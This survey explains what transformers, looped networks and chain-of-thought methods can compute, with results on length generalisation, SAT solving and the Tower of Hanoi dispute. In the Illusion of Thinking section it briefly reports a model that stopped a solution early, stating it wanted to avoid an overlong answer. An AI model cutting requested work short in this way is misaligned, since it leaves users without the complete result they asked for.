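| 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | |
| 5 | 5 × 6 = 30 | |
| 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | |
| 7 | 30 − 12 = 18 | |

In a balanced expression, the number of operations grows much faster than the number of levels. An expression with 1,024 numbers has 1,023 operations but only 10 levels. If each operation needs the result of the one before, however, there are about as many levels as operations, and the loop saves no steps.

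The loop also needs a larger network because its vectors have to hold all the results of a level at once. In Xu and Sato's construction, the number of weights grows with the size of the graph. The chain's construction needs only enough weights to compute one node. Both proofs allow a different network for each input size, so they show what networks can compute, but not whether one set of weights works at every length.

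Xu and Sato also showed that a chain generally can't match a looped network with as many passes as the chain has tokens, whatever tokens it contains. As shown earlier, a constant-depth circuit can replace a chain of log n tokens. A chain of (log n)² tokens consists of log n such blocks, so a circuit of depth about log n can replace it. A looped network with (log n)² passes can do everything that threshold circuits of depth (log n)² can do, which complexity theorists believe is more than circuits of depth log n can do.

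They trained both kinds of model on tasks that suit parallel computation, with problem sizes between 16 and 64. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Loop, 4 passes | Loop, 8 passes | Chain, 16 steps | Chain, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 operations, as in the ball puzzle | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 100 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 82.5 |
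| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 94.8 |

The loops needed far fewer steps, but the longest chains were slightly more accurate on connectivity and edit distance. A pass takes much more arithmetic than a new token. Xu and Sato argue that comparing passes with tokens is still fair when speed matters, because writing a token leaves most of the hardware idle while stored vectors are fetched, whereas a pass uses the hardware fully.

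### Chains that use random choices

Chain of thought has an advantage over looped networks when a problem calls for randomness. A language model usually samples each token from the probabilities it computes, so a chain can carry out a randomised algorithm, whereas the passes of a looped network are deterministic.

One such problem is to estimate how many assignments satisfy a formula such as "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and not x₄". Counting them exactly is intractable for large formulas. A randomised algorithm can draw samples, check each one and use the share that pass to estimate the total. For any ε, the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with high probability, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε. Xu and Sato proved that chains of polynomial length can match this guarantee on such problems. They also proved that looped networks with polynomially many passes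 can't always do so, assuming that some counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one.

That assumption is less secure than the conjectures behind the TC0 results. Many complexity theorists expect that efficient randomised algorithms can always be made deterministic with at most a polynomial increase in running time. If that conjecture holds in its usual general form, the assumption is false. A designer could also give a looped network random numbers in its input, which would let it run the same algorithms. The advantage therefore comes from access to randomness, and writing tokens is one way to get it.

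### What training can guarantee

Being able to express every problem in P doesn't mean that a transformer can learn chains that stay correct on longer inputs. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues extended the C-RASP theory to written steps. A task has a guarantee if some C-RASP program, working only by counting and looking a fixed distance back, can choose every next token of the chain. They proved that with a finite vocabulary and standard positional encodings, every task with such a chain is in TC0:

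1. The program keeps a fixed number of counts. Everything it writes depends on the input only through the values of those counts at the last few input positions.
2. Each count is at most n, so the counts together have at most $n^c$ possible combinations of values for some constant c, like the vectors in the earlier proof for fixed-depth transformers.
3. Each combination determines the whole chain, including the final answer. A table with $n^c$ rows can therefore list the answer for every combination.
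4. A threshold circuit of constant depth can compute the counts and look up the right row.

The length of the chain makes no difference, because the table stores only final answers. A chain of a million tokens that keeps only a few counts from the input can do no more than a short one.

If state tracking is outside TC0, as most theorists believe, no format with a finite vocabulary guarantees length generalisation on the ball puzzle, even though a transformer can express the solution by writing one step per swap. The theorem applies to the idealised learner described earlier and predicts failure at some sufficiently long test length, but a trained model could still do well at twice its training length.

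Written steps do help with some tasks inside TC0. No C-RASP program can compute parity immediately, but one can compute it by writing intermediate steps. The model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", and stops when it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For 1101 it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. Each step only requires comparing two counts. A more obvious format gives the running answer after every bit, which for 1101 is "odd, even, even, odd". The model then has to find the third bit to write the third word, and in a long string it can't do this by counting or by looking a fixed distance back.

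### Signposts and logged changes

The same difficulty affects most step-by-step methods. In the ball puzzle, a model that has processed 36 swaps has to find the 37th and copy it into the chain. No C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings, because the same fragment can occur in many places and the model can't identify which one it has reached.

Kraus and colleagues remove this obstacle with signposts, tokens that each label one place in the input. If the 37th swap carries the label ⟨37⟩, the model writes ⟨37⟩ and finds the matching label in the input. Attention can find the match by checking whether two tokens are equal, without having learned anything specific about ⟨37⟩. The vocabulary must grow with the input, so the finite-vocabulary theorem no longer applies.

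A second obstacle is finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. If the chain records that Ann held red, then blue, then green, then blue, the model has to identify the last of these entries. This is the lamp problem from earlier, which also has no C-RASP program. The solution is to log each change along with the value it replaced: "red to blue", "blue to green", "green to blue". The current value then follows from counts alone:

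| Ann's balls | At the start | Received | Given away | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann holds the ball with a balance of 1. The order of the entries no longer matters.

A chain can simulate any Turing machine if it uses signposts for the tape's cells and logs changes to those cells. Each step takes four tokens: the machine's state, the current cell's signpost, a separator and the change. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with this format, the idealised learner length-generalises on every task that an algorithm can solve. A run of N steps takes about 4N tokens, and so about 8N² attention scores per layer if the input is much shorter than the chain.

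Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but they also have a maximum text length, so they need at most half as many signposts as there are tokens in the longest text, since each signpost accompanies another token. To train signposts that short examples wouldn't reach, the researchers start each example's numbering at a random point, as Huang and colleagues did with positions. Changing the positional encoding is another way past the barrier. Jiang and colleagues had already obtained a universal guarantee with custom encodings, but their chains can be longer because they store numbers in unary, writing 5 as five marks.

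### Tests at twice the training length

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on problems of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. On parity, the chain that logs only changes stayed accurate up to twice the training length, while the chain with a running answer for every bit failed. Signposts made the models much better at evaluating nested true-or-false formulas. On the puzzle with five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and logging changes as well extended this further.

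They also examined first errors in a variant with only two kinds of object, where the same object appears in several places. Signposts reduced the number of wrongly copied swaps. On longer inputs, most of the remaining errors were wrong state updates, which logging the changes kept rare. Each part of the format thus reduced the kind of error the theory predicts it should.

These results are better than a typical run's, because the researchers trained every format with seven random seeds and three settings, then reported only the three runs that did best on a validation set. That set included inputs of up to twice the training length, so longer inputs influenced which networks they kept. With training lengths of up to 50, parity and formulas gave similar results, but only one run generalised on the five objects. Kraus and colleagues suspect that those networks needed more training.

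The formats also helped three older open-weight language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that had no training on these tasks. With ordinary numbers as signposts and five worked examples in the prompt, the models generally did better on formulas and on the five objects, most clearly at longer lengths. In another test, the models read a list of variable assignments and had to give the final values without writing any steps. Adding comments such as "1 -> 0" to the list raised the accuracy of all three. Since the models wrote no steps, this gain came from the information in the input and not from extra computation.

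### Copying the last line or keeping only the last state

Other researchers have avoided long-distance lookup by keeping everything the next step needs close by. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, write each step as a complete copy of the previous one with a small change. For 4324 + 139, the chain removes one digit from each number per line and adds one digit to the answer:

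| Digits not yet added | Digits added in this line | Carry | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 432 and 13 | 4 + 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 43 and 1 | 2 + 3 + 1 | 0 | 63 |
| 4 | 3 + 1 | 0 | 463 |
| none | 4 | 0 | 4463 |

The repeated copying makes the chain long. Adding two n-digit numbers this way takes n lines of about 1.5n digits each, or roughly 15,000 digits when n = 100. However, the model never reads more than the last 500 tokens, which is enough to contain the line it is copying.

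The copying depends on a suitable positional encoding. In the one Hou and colleagues chose, some attention heads attend only to the nearest few tokens and the others use no positional information. Other encodings did worse on longer numbers, and so did the same network when it had to answer without written steps. The network copies by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and repeating what came next. In the 2025 version of the paper, Hou and colleagues proved that this method can simulate a Turing machine if no sequence of n tokens repeats, for a fixed n. Random digits usually meet this condition, but a tape full of zeros doesn't.

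Hou and colleagues also trained transformers on ten randomly generated Turing machines. The networks predicted the next state almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. The test covered only single steps, and the researchers acknowledge that errors could accumulate over a complete run.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes an inductive scratchpad, in which each new state depends only on the question and the previous state. The model can't attend to older states, and positions restart with each state, so its input has the same form at the 40th step as at the fourth. With a question of n tokens and states of s tokens, each written token needs about n + s attention scores, however long the chain becomes.

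An experiment on graphs of 24 nodes compared an ordinary scratchpad with an inductive one. The task was to follow the edges from one node and report whether another node lies on the same ring. The chain always took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test, with the same number of nodes. With an ordinary scratchpad, the model was perfect on the training graphs but failed on the test graphs, because it had learned how long the chain should be. With the inductive scratchpad, it generalised to the longer chains.

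| Format | Task | Longest in training | Longer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Program | Adding two numbers | 50 digits | 98% correct at 100 |
| Turing Program | Multiplying by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 97% at 100 |
| Turing Program | Carrying out a list of arithmetic operations | 50 operations | over 97% at 80 |
| Turing Program | Gradient descent on a list of data points | 50 points | over 95% at 80, allowing small rounding errors |
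| Inductive scratchpad | Parity | 30 bits | generalises to 50–55 |
| Inductive scratchpad | Addition with random spaces between digits | 10 digits | generalises to 18 |
| Inductive scratchpad | Addition with random tokens in the input | 4 digits | generalises to 26 |

The last row has the highest ratio, 6.5, but also the least natural input. In all these formats, a person has to know the algorithm and write out its steps for the training data. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that hard tasks require this help. Under technical assumptions, they proved that giving a transformer space to write intermediate steps doesn't help on a variant of the ring task if the model is trained only on the final answer.

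### Summaries in place of the full text

A long chain is expensive because every new token attends to all the earlier ones, including those that no longer matter. In summarised chain of thought, the model writes a segment of text, ends it with a summary and continues from the summary alone. If each segment has s tokens, it takes about s²/2 attention scores per layer. A chain of T tokens has T/s segments, so the total is

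$$\frac{T}{s}\cdot\frac{s^2}{2} = \frac{T\,s}{2} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{T^2}{2}.$$

For a million tokens in segments of 1,000, this is 500 million scores per layer instead of 500 billion.

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) showed that when a transformer simulates a Turing machine, the total text has to grow with the number of steps the machine takes (its time), but each segment only has to grow with the amount of tape the machine uses (its memory). Their construction keeps the text between summaries about as long as the summaries themselves, because summarizing too often would fill most of the text with summaries and summarizing too rarely would make the segments long.

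They tested this on Sudoku by training transformers to imitate a search that fills in cells and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Every segment had 512 tokens plus a summary of the current position. A 12-layer model trained on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens to solve solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which take 1 million to 9 million tokens, roughly 240 to 2,200 times the longest chain in training.

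If errors are independent and any one ruins the solution, a 92% success rate on million-token solutions means about one error per 12 million tokens. Summaries make this reliability easier to achieve because every segment resembles those in training.

This is generalisation to harder puzzles of the same size. Every standard Sudoku has 81 cells, and the search needs about as much memory for an easy puzzle as for a hard one, so the summaries don't grow. A 256-cell Sudoku would need longer summaries than any in training, and the usual problems of length generalisation would return.

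Ordinary chains, which have no summaries, did much worse in the same experiments. Six layers were enough to learn the search with summaries. Without them, six-layer models failed on chains much longer than those in training, and a model trained on chains of up to 16,384 tokens was inaccurate well below that length. Increasing the depth to eight layers largely fixed the failure within the training range. Storing activations with 32 bits instead of 16 made almost no difference, although theories of models with a fixed number of layers suggest that long texts need more precision.

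### When written proofs lower accuracy

Written steps can also make a model less accurate on longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) compared models that write a proof before judging whether a logical statement is true with models that answer immediately. They trained both kinds on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. Writing a proof generally improved accuracy on two varied families of statements with relatively short proofs. On two narrower families, the models that answered immediately were more accurate, by up to 50 percentage points in the family with the longest proofs.

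The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on longer problems they often didn't finish, so part of the loss comes from incomplete proofs rather than faulty logic. Tong and colleagues also checked the written steps with the proof checker Lean and found errors in some proofs that reached the right verdict.

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports more favourable results for written steps, which almost always improved generalisation on two tasks about nested structures. Longer inputs and deeper nesting both remained hard, especially deeper nesting.

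The family with the 50-point gap is based on the pigeonhole principle. If there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. In the version Tong and colleagues used, each pigeon may enter only certain holes. The proofs can be exponentially long, but deciding whether every pigeon can have its own hole is a matching problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. The training proofs came from a search that tries alternatives one by one, so the models learned to write out a far longer computation than the question requires.

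## Problems whose cost grows exponentially

Unlike the pigeonhole question, satisfiability has no known polynomial method, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

Suppose a solver takes 1.3ⁿ steps on a formula with n variables, where the base 1.3 is only an illustration. The table compares this with the work of a fixed-depth transformer (n²) and of a looped transformer with n passes (n³).

| n | n² | n³ | 1.3ⁿ |
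|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | about 36,000 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 512,000 | about 1.3 billion |
| 120 | 14,400 | 1.7 million | about 5 × 10¹³ |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8 million | about 6 × 10²² |

When the number of variables rises from 40 to 200, quadratic work grows 25-fold, cubic work 125-fold, and the exponential search about 10¹⁸-fold. At a billion steps a second, the search takes 36 microseconds for 40 variables and about two million years for 200.

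At n = 40, the looped transformer does more arithmetic than the search needs, so solving formulas of that size doesn't show whether a network has found an efficient method or merely has enough computation for a crude one. The faster algorithms announced in 2026 make no difference at these sizes.

### Why polynomial work can't solve every formula

If P and NP differ, no network with polynomial work answers every formula correctly. The argument turns the network into an algorithm:

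1. Satisfiability is NP-complete, as Cook proved in 1971. This means that a polynomial-time procedure can rewrite any problem in NP as a formula that has a solution exactly when the original problem does.
2. Suppose a network with fixed weights answers every formula correctly, and its total work, including the handling of long numbers, is at most polynomial in the length of the formula.
3. An ordinary computer can carry out the network's arithmetic, so the network is a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability.
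4. Combined with the rewriting in step 1, this algorithm solves every problem in NP in polynomial time, so P equals NP.

The argument applies to any network design, including graph networks with n² rounds, looped networks with n³ passes and chains of thought with n⁴ tokens. Training a separate network for each input size wouldn't help much either. If that worked, polynomial-size circuits could solve satisfiability, which most theorists also doubt.

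Deciding whether a formula has a solution isn't much easier than finding one. Someone with a network that always decides correctly could first check that the formula has a solution, then set x₁ to true and ask whether the rest still has one. If not, x₁ must be false. Repeating this for each variable finds a full solution to a 200-variable formula with at most 201 questions.

However, the argument doesn't show how many formulas the network gets wrong, or at what size it first fails.

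### What unlimited looping allows

A looped network can also run for more than polynomially many passes, but its memory limits how many can be useful. A state of s bits has at most 2ˢ possible values. Each pass computes the next state from the current state and the unchanged input, so once a state recurs, the states that followed it recur too. This must happen within 2ˢ passes, and later passes can't produce any new states.

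A network with 10 bits of state can make at most 1,024 passes before a state repeats. With c·log₂ n bits, the limit is $n^c$ passes, which is polynomial, so even running such a network forever doesn't get around the P versus NP argument. Passing through 1.3ⁿ different states takes at least 0.38n bits, or 76 bits when n = 200. Trying every assignment in turn takes n bits to store the current assignment and a few more to track which condition to check.

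Most looped networks have a vector for every token, so they have far more memory than this. With unlimited passes and a state that grows polynomially, a looped network could in principle solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which contains all of NP. In practice, looped networks are limited by time rather than memory. The same limit applies to summarised chain of thought, where the summary acts as the state.

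Training a network to make such long runs is also difficult. The usual method of computing gradients stores the state after every pass. At a megabyte per state, the 1.3 billion steps in the table at n = 80 would take more than a thousand terabytes. The network would also have to average at most one error per 12 billion steps to have a 90% chance of finishing the run without one. Some errors are tolerable in a search for a solution, because the final assignment is easy to check, but not in a proof that no solution exists.

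Training data is also hard to label, because someone has to solve each formula to know whether it has a solution, and the computation this takes also grows exponentially. Researchers therefore train networks on small formulas and short runs, then test whether the learned step keeps working in longer runs.

### NeuroSAT

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a graph network called NeuroSAT in this way. The graph has one node for each condition and two for each variable x, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false". In each round, each condition node first receives messages from the variable nodes that appear in it. Each variable node then receives messages from the conditions it appears in and from its opposite. After the last round, every variable node outputs a vote, and the average vote is the network's prediction of whether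 the formula has a solution.

The researchers built the training formulas in pairs so that the network couldn't rely on simple statistics. They added random conditions until a classical solver reported that no solution was left, then reversed one variable in the last condition to make the formula solvable again. Here is a small example with four conditions:

- x₁ or x₂
- x₁ or not x₂
- not x₁ or x₂
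- not x₁ or not x₂

Each condition rules out one of the four possible assignments, so there is no solution. Changing "not x₂" to "x₂" in the last line makes the formula solvable, with both variables true.

NeuroSAT trained on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, always with 26 rounds. The only label was whether each formula had a solution. On new formulas with 40 variables, it was right 85% of the time, with 96% accuracy on unsolvable formulas and 73% on solvable ones.

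Selsam and colleagues then looked at the votes after each round. At first nearly all the nodes voted weakly for "no solution". On formulas that the network correctly classified as solvable, the votes suddenly switched to a confident "yes" and stayed there. By then the vectors of the variable nodes had formed two clusters, one for statements that were true in a solution and one for those that were false. Reading off the clusters gave a correct assignment for 70% of the solvable formulas. The network had learned to search for solutions even though its training data contained no solutions.

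A formula with 200 variables has 2¹⁶⁰ times as many assignments as one with 40. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of the solvable 200-variable formulas in the 26 rounds used in training. Its search continued to work in longer runs, and it solved 25% with four times as many rounds.

Selsam and colleagues also tested NeuroSAT on formulas that encode graph problems, such as colouring a graph so that neighbours have different colours. The graphs had ten nodes on average, but the formulas had more than two and a half times as many conditions as the 40-variable training formulas. With 512 rounds, NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 solvable problems.

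These results are consistent with the worst-case argument, which implies only that a network doing polynomial work must fail on some formulas. NeuroSAT did polynomial work and failed on 75% of the solvable formulas with 200 variables. Its successes show that many random formulas of this kind need much less work than the worst ones.

NeuroSAT never reached high confidence that a formula had no solution. A solution is a short certificate, since anyone can check its 200 values against the conditions in moments. No comparably short certificate is known for unsolvable formulas in general, and most theorists think none exists. To prove there is no solution, a method has to rule out every assignment, individually or in groups, and keep track of what it has ruled out. NeuroSAT searched unsystematically for as long as it ran. Its 96% accuracy on unsolvable formulas came from answering "no solution"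 by default, and a program that always gave that answer would score 100% on them.

Selsam and colleagues trained the same design to recognise unsolvable formulas by changing the data. They hid one of three small contradictions in every unsolvable training formula, and the new network reached 100% accuracy on similar test formulas. As far as they could tell, it had memorised the contradictions rather than learning a general way to prove that a formula is unsolvable.

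### Larger training formulas and more attempts

In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues tested what improves networks of this type. Their best design has one node per variable and learns to output an assignment directly. A formula can have many solutions, and training against a single one penalises the network for finding another. They therefore used a solver to find the solution closest to the network's current guess and made that the target. For networks trained only on solvable formulas of up to 100 variables, this raised the share of solvable test formulas they solved from 47.4% to 59.6%.

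The improvement took a lot of computation because the solver had to run again whenever the guess changed. For one set of harder formulas, which included unsolvable ones, the researchers dropped this method because the targets took too long to compute.

The size of the training formulas made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of solvable formulas that two networks solved within 100 rounds.

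| Variables in training | 40 variables | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–40 | 79.0 | 48.3 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| 10–100 | 81.2 | 58.7 | 68.2 | 36.5 |

The 68.2% figure may be wrong, because it is higher than the result for 100 variables and doesn't quite match the 66% implied by the overall accuracy reported for the same test. The results at 400 variables are consistent with each other and show the clearest advantage for training on larger formulas.

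Among the formulas it solved, the first network took an average of 16 rounds for those with 40 variables and 41 rounds for those with 400. The 400-variable formulas it solved were probably the easier ones, since it left 97% of formulas that size unsolved after 100 rounds.

Because the network starts from random vectors, it can also try the same formula several times. On 40-variable formulas, overall accuracy rose from 84% with one attempt of 25 rounds to 93% with five attempts of 125 rounds. The researchers counted every failure to find a solution as an answer of "no solution", so the network was always correct on the unsolvable half of the formulas. The share of solvable formulas it solved therefore rose from about 68% to 86%.

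Repeated attempts help because the network behaves like an optimiser. Mojžíšek and colleagues found that the number of violated conditions drops quickly in the first rounds, then more slowly, and that the network can get stuck at an assignment that violates only a few. Starting again may lead to an assignment that violates fewer.

Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, relied even more on parallel attempts. Their network learns to assign an energy to a single condition. The energy is a number that is low when an assignment of the variables satisfies the condition. For a whole formula, they add up the energies of its conditions and move many candidate assignments towards lower totals, replacing bad candidates with copies of better ones. The training formulas had 10 to 20 variables.

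| Candidates | Solved, 20 variables | Solved, 50 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 64 | 70 | 7 |
| 128 | 78 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 43 |

With 1,024 candidates, answers to the 50-variable formulas violated an average of less than one of the 218 conditions, yet 57 formulas remained unsolved. Satisfying nearly every condition is much easier than satisfying all of them. Using 1,024 candidates instead of 8 takes 128 times as much work, and it was still not enough to solve most formulas two and a half times the size of the largest in training.

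### Graph networks and classical solvers

The difficulty of a random formula depends on the ratio of conditions to variables. As this ratio rises, formulas go from almost always having many solutions to almost never having any. For large formulas, the change happens abruptly, at a ratio of about 4.27 with three variables per condition and about 9.93 with four. Solvable formulas just below these thresholds tend to be the hardest to solve.

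Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) compared networks and classical methods around both thresholds in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. They trained NeuroSAT and a successor, QuerySAT, on formulas with 16 to 256 variables. QuerySAT proposes an assignment in every round and receives feedback on how well that assignment satisfies the conditions. Both networks trained on a loss that measures how far each condition is from being satisfied, so they needed no labels from a solver. NeuroSAT did much better with this loss than when trained on a solver's solutions.

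At test time the researchers tried 32 rounds, 512 rounds and 2n rounds, where n is the number of variables. Using 2n rounds worked about as well as using 512 and took less time on small formulas. It also gives formulas with more than 256 variables more than 512 rounds. Each round takes work proportional to n, so the total work with 2n rounds grows as n².

The strongest classical method in the comparison was focused Metropolis search. It picks a violated condition at random, picks a variable in it and usually changes that variable's value if this reduces the number of violated conditions. Sometimes it accepts a change that increases that number, which helps it escape dead ends. Simulated annealing works similarly but picks variables from the whole formula and accepts fewer bad changes over time. The time limits for both also grew as n².

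The table gives the percentage of solvable formulas of up to 256 variables that each method solved, for three and four variables per condition. It also gives the highest ratio of conditions to variables at which each method should still succeed on very large formulas.

| Method | Solved, three per condition | Solved, four | Highest ratio, three | Highest ratio, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 47.5 | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
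| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 66.6 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 82.6 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 100.0 | 95.2 | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The networks come close to the classical methods only on the easier kind of formula, which most earlier studies used. Both networks became less accurate at 1,024 variables, four times the largest training size, while the classical methods remained stable. On formulas of that size with three variables per condition, NeuroSAT averaged about 15 seconds and QuerySAT 134, compared with under 2 for focused Metropolis search.

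Every method's score may be slightly too high, because Skenderi and colleagues could count a formula as solvable only if at least one method had solved it. They found most of the solutions by running focused Metropolis search for ten times longer than in the comparison.

Letting the number of rounds grow with n also matters in theory. Graph networks with a fixed number of rounds provably can't solve certain random problems near the threshold, but Skenderi and colleagues note that this proof no longer applies when the number of rounds grows with the size of the formula. The learned step must still be good enough to make use of the extra rounds, and on the harder formulas a hand-written rule of a few lines did better.

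### Formulas that are hard for solvers

If language models solved formulas by searching, formulas that require a longer search from a solver should also be harder for the models. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) begins by testing whether language models' results show the same abrupt change as the ratio of conditions to variables rises. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, points out that this pattern would be weak evidence of search, because in random formulas the difficulty for solvers changes with the ratio, and a model could be responding to the ratio alone.

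Verma therefore built unsolvable formulas with nearly the same ratio but different difficulty. In these formulas, each edge of a graph is a true-or-false variable, and each node requires an odd or an even number of its edges to be true. Each true edge is counted at two nodes, so the counts must add up to an even number. A formula therefore has no solution if an odd number of its nodes require an odd count.

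Standard solvers don't use this shortcut. They derive new conditions from old ones. Every proof of that kind is exponentially long for well-connected graphs, but short proofs exist for ladder-shaped graphs. With about 60 variables, one solver reached 51 times as many dead ends on the well-connected graphs as on the ladders.

Three language models had to say whether each formula had a solution. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

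| Formulas | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable, ladder (short proofs) | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Unsolvable, well connected (long proofs) | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Unsolvable, random with many conditions | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Solvable, random | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Llama 4 did better on the formulas that were harder for the solver, while the other two models did worse on them. Averaged over the three models, the difference was 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. All three did badly on the random unsolvable formulas, although these were the easiest of the unsolvable formulas for the solver.

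The 51-fold difference makes the test look more decisive than it is. The models saw formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, and at 24 variables the solver's difference was 3.6-fold. The models also guessed much of the time. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 called 88.3% of unsolvable formulas solvable. A model that usually answers "solvable" scores well on solvable formulas without finding any solutions, so models in that study also had to give an assignment, which was then checked.

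A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the verdicts didn't come from a search. Verma took five formulas that encode the pigeonhole principle, renamed their variables and shuffled their conditions, which changes neither the logic nor the length of the shortest proof. Llama 3.3 had judged all five correctly in their standard form but got only 6.7% of the rewritten versions right.

Verma also counted the tokens the models wrote. If a reasoning model adjusted its chain of thought to the difficulty of a formula, it should write more for formulas with longer proofs. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra typically wrote 8,385 tokens for the well-connected graphs and 9,998 for the ladders. On larger formulas with twice the limit, it wrote more for the well-connected graphs, but the difference could have been due to chance. Nemotron reached the 16,384-token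 limit on every random unsolvable formula for which it gave a verdict, and nearly all those verdicts were wrong.

These counts show that the length of a chain of thought is a poor guide to how much search a solver would need. They don't prove that the model used its tokens badly, because difficulty depends on the method, and a proof that takes a solver a few dozen steps may take thousands of tokens to write out in words.

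### Long answers that need little search

Some problems take exponentially many steps simply because the answer is exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes are stacked in order of size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, the other n − 1 disks must all be on the second. Afterwards they have to move again, onto the largest. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

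$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1.$$

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the length of the solution, but choosing the next move stays easy. Every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three pegs. Every even-numbered move is the only legal one that does not move the smallest disk. For three disks, numbered from the smallest, the moves involve disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1.

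Solving the puzzle also takes little memory. Each of the n disks is on one of three pegs, so there are 3ⁿ arrangements, and about 1.6n bits are enough to record one. With 20 disks, the solution takes more than a million moves, but each arrangement fits in 32 bits.

Unlike the Tower of Hanoi, satisfiability has short answers. A solution for 200 variables is 200 values long, but finding it may take an enormous search. Satisfiability is only conjectured to need exponential time, whereas writing out the Hanoi moves certainly does. A network's failure at one of these problems is therefore weak evidence about its ability to solve the other.

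### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Tower of Hanoi became the best-known example in an argument about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The tests used four puzzles of adjustable size, one of them the Tower of Hanoi, with 25 attempts at each size. A solution counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

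On every puzzle, accuracy fell to about zero beyond some size. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight disks, or 255 moves. Its chain of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the point of collapse, although it was well below the 64,000-token limit. The other models showed the same pattern, most strongly o3-mini. Even when the prompt included the solution method, the models failed at roughly the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in how they scale their reasoning.

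Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the tests. The clearest error was in the River Crossing puzzle, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the researchers marked models wrong for not solving it. This error doesn't explain all the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

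Lawsen also argued that the answers were too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, the lengths are:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks or more, but not eight. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain why the chains became shorter, but not the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found within the solutions.

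When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves for 15 disks, they almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is plausible because the program is a standard textbook exercise. It shows that the models could state the method, but it doesn't show whether they could carry it out for thousands of moves, which is the ability that matters for length generalisation.

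*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, supports parts of both positions. It also criticises the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, its researchers divided the task into smaller pieces so that a model didn't have to write the whole solution at once. According to The Decoder, this worked reasonably well up to seven disks, but performance still collapsed at eight. The length of a single answer therefore can't fully explain the collapse.

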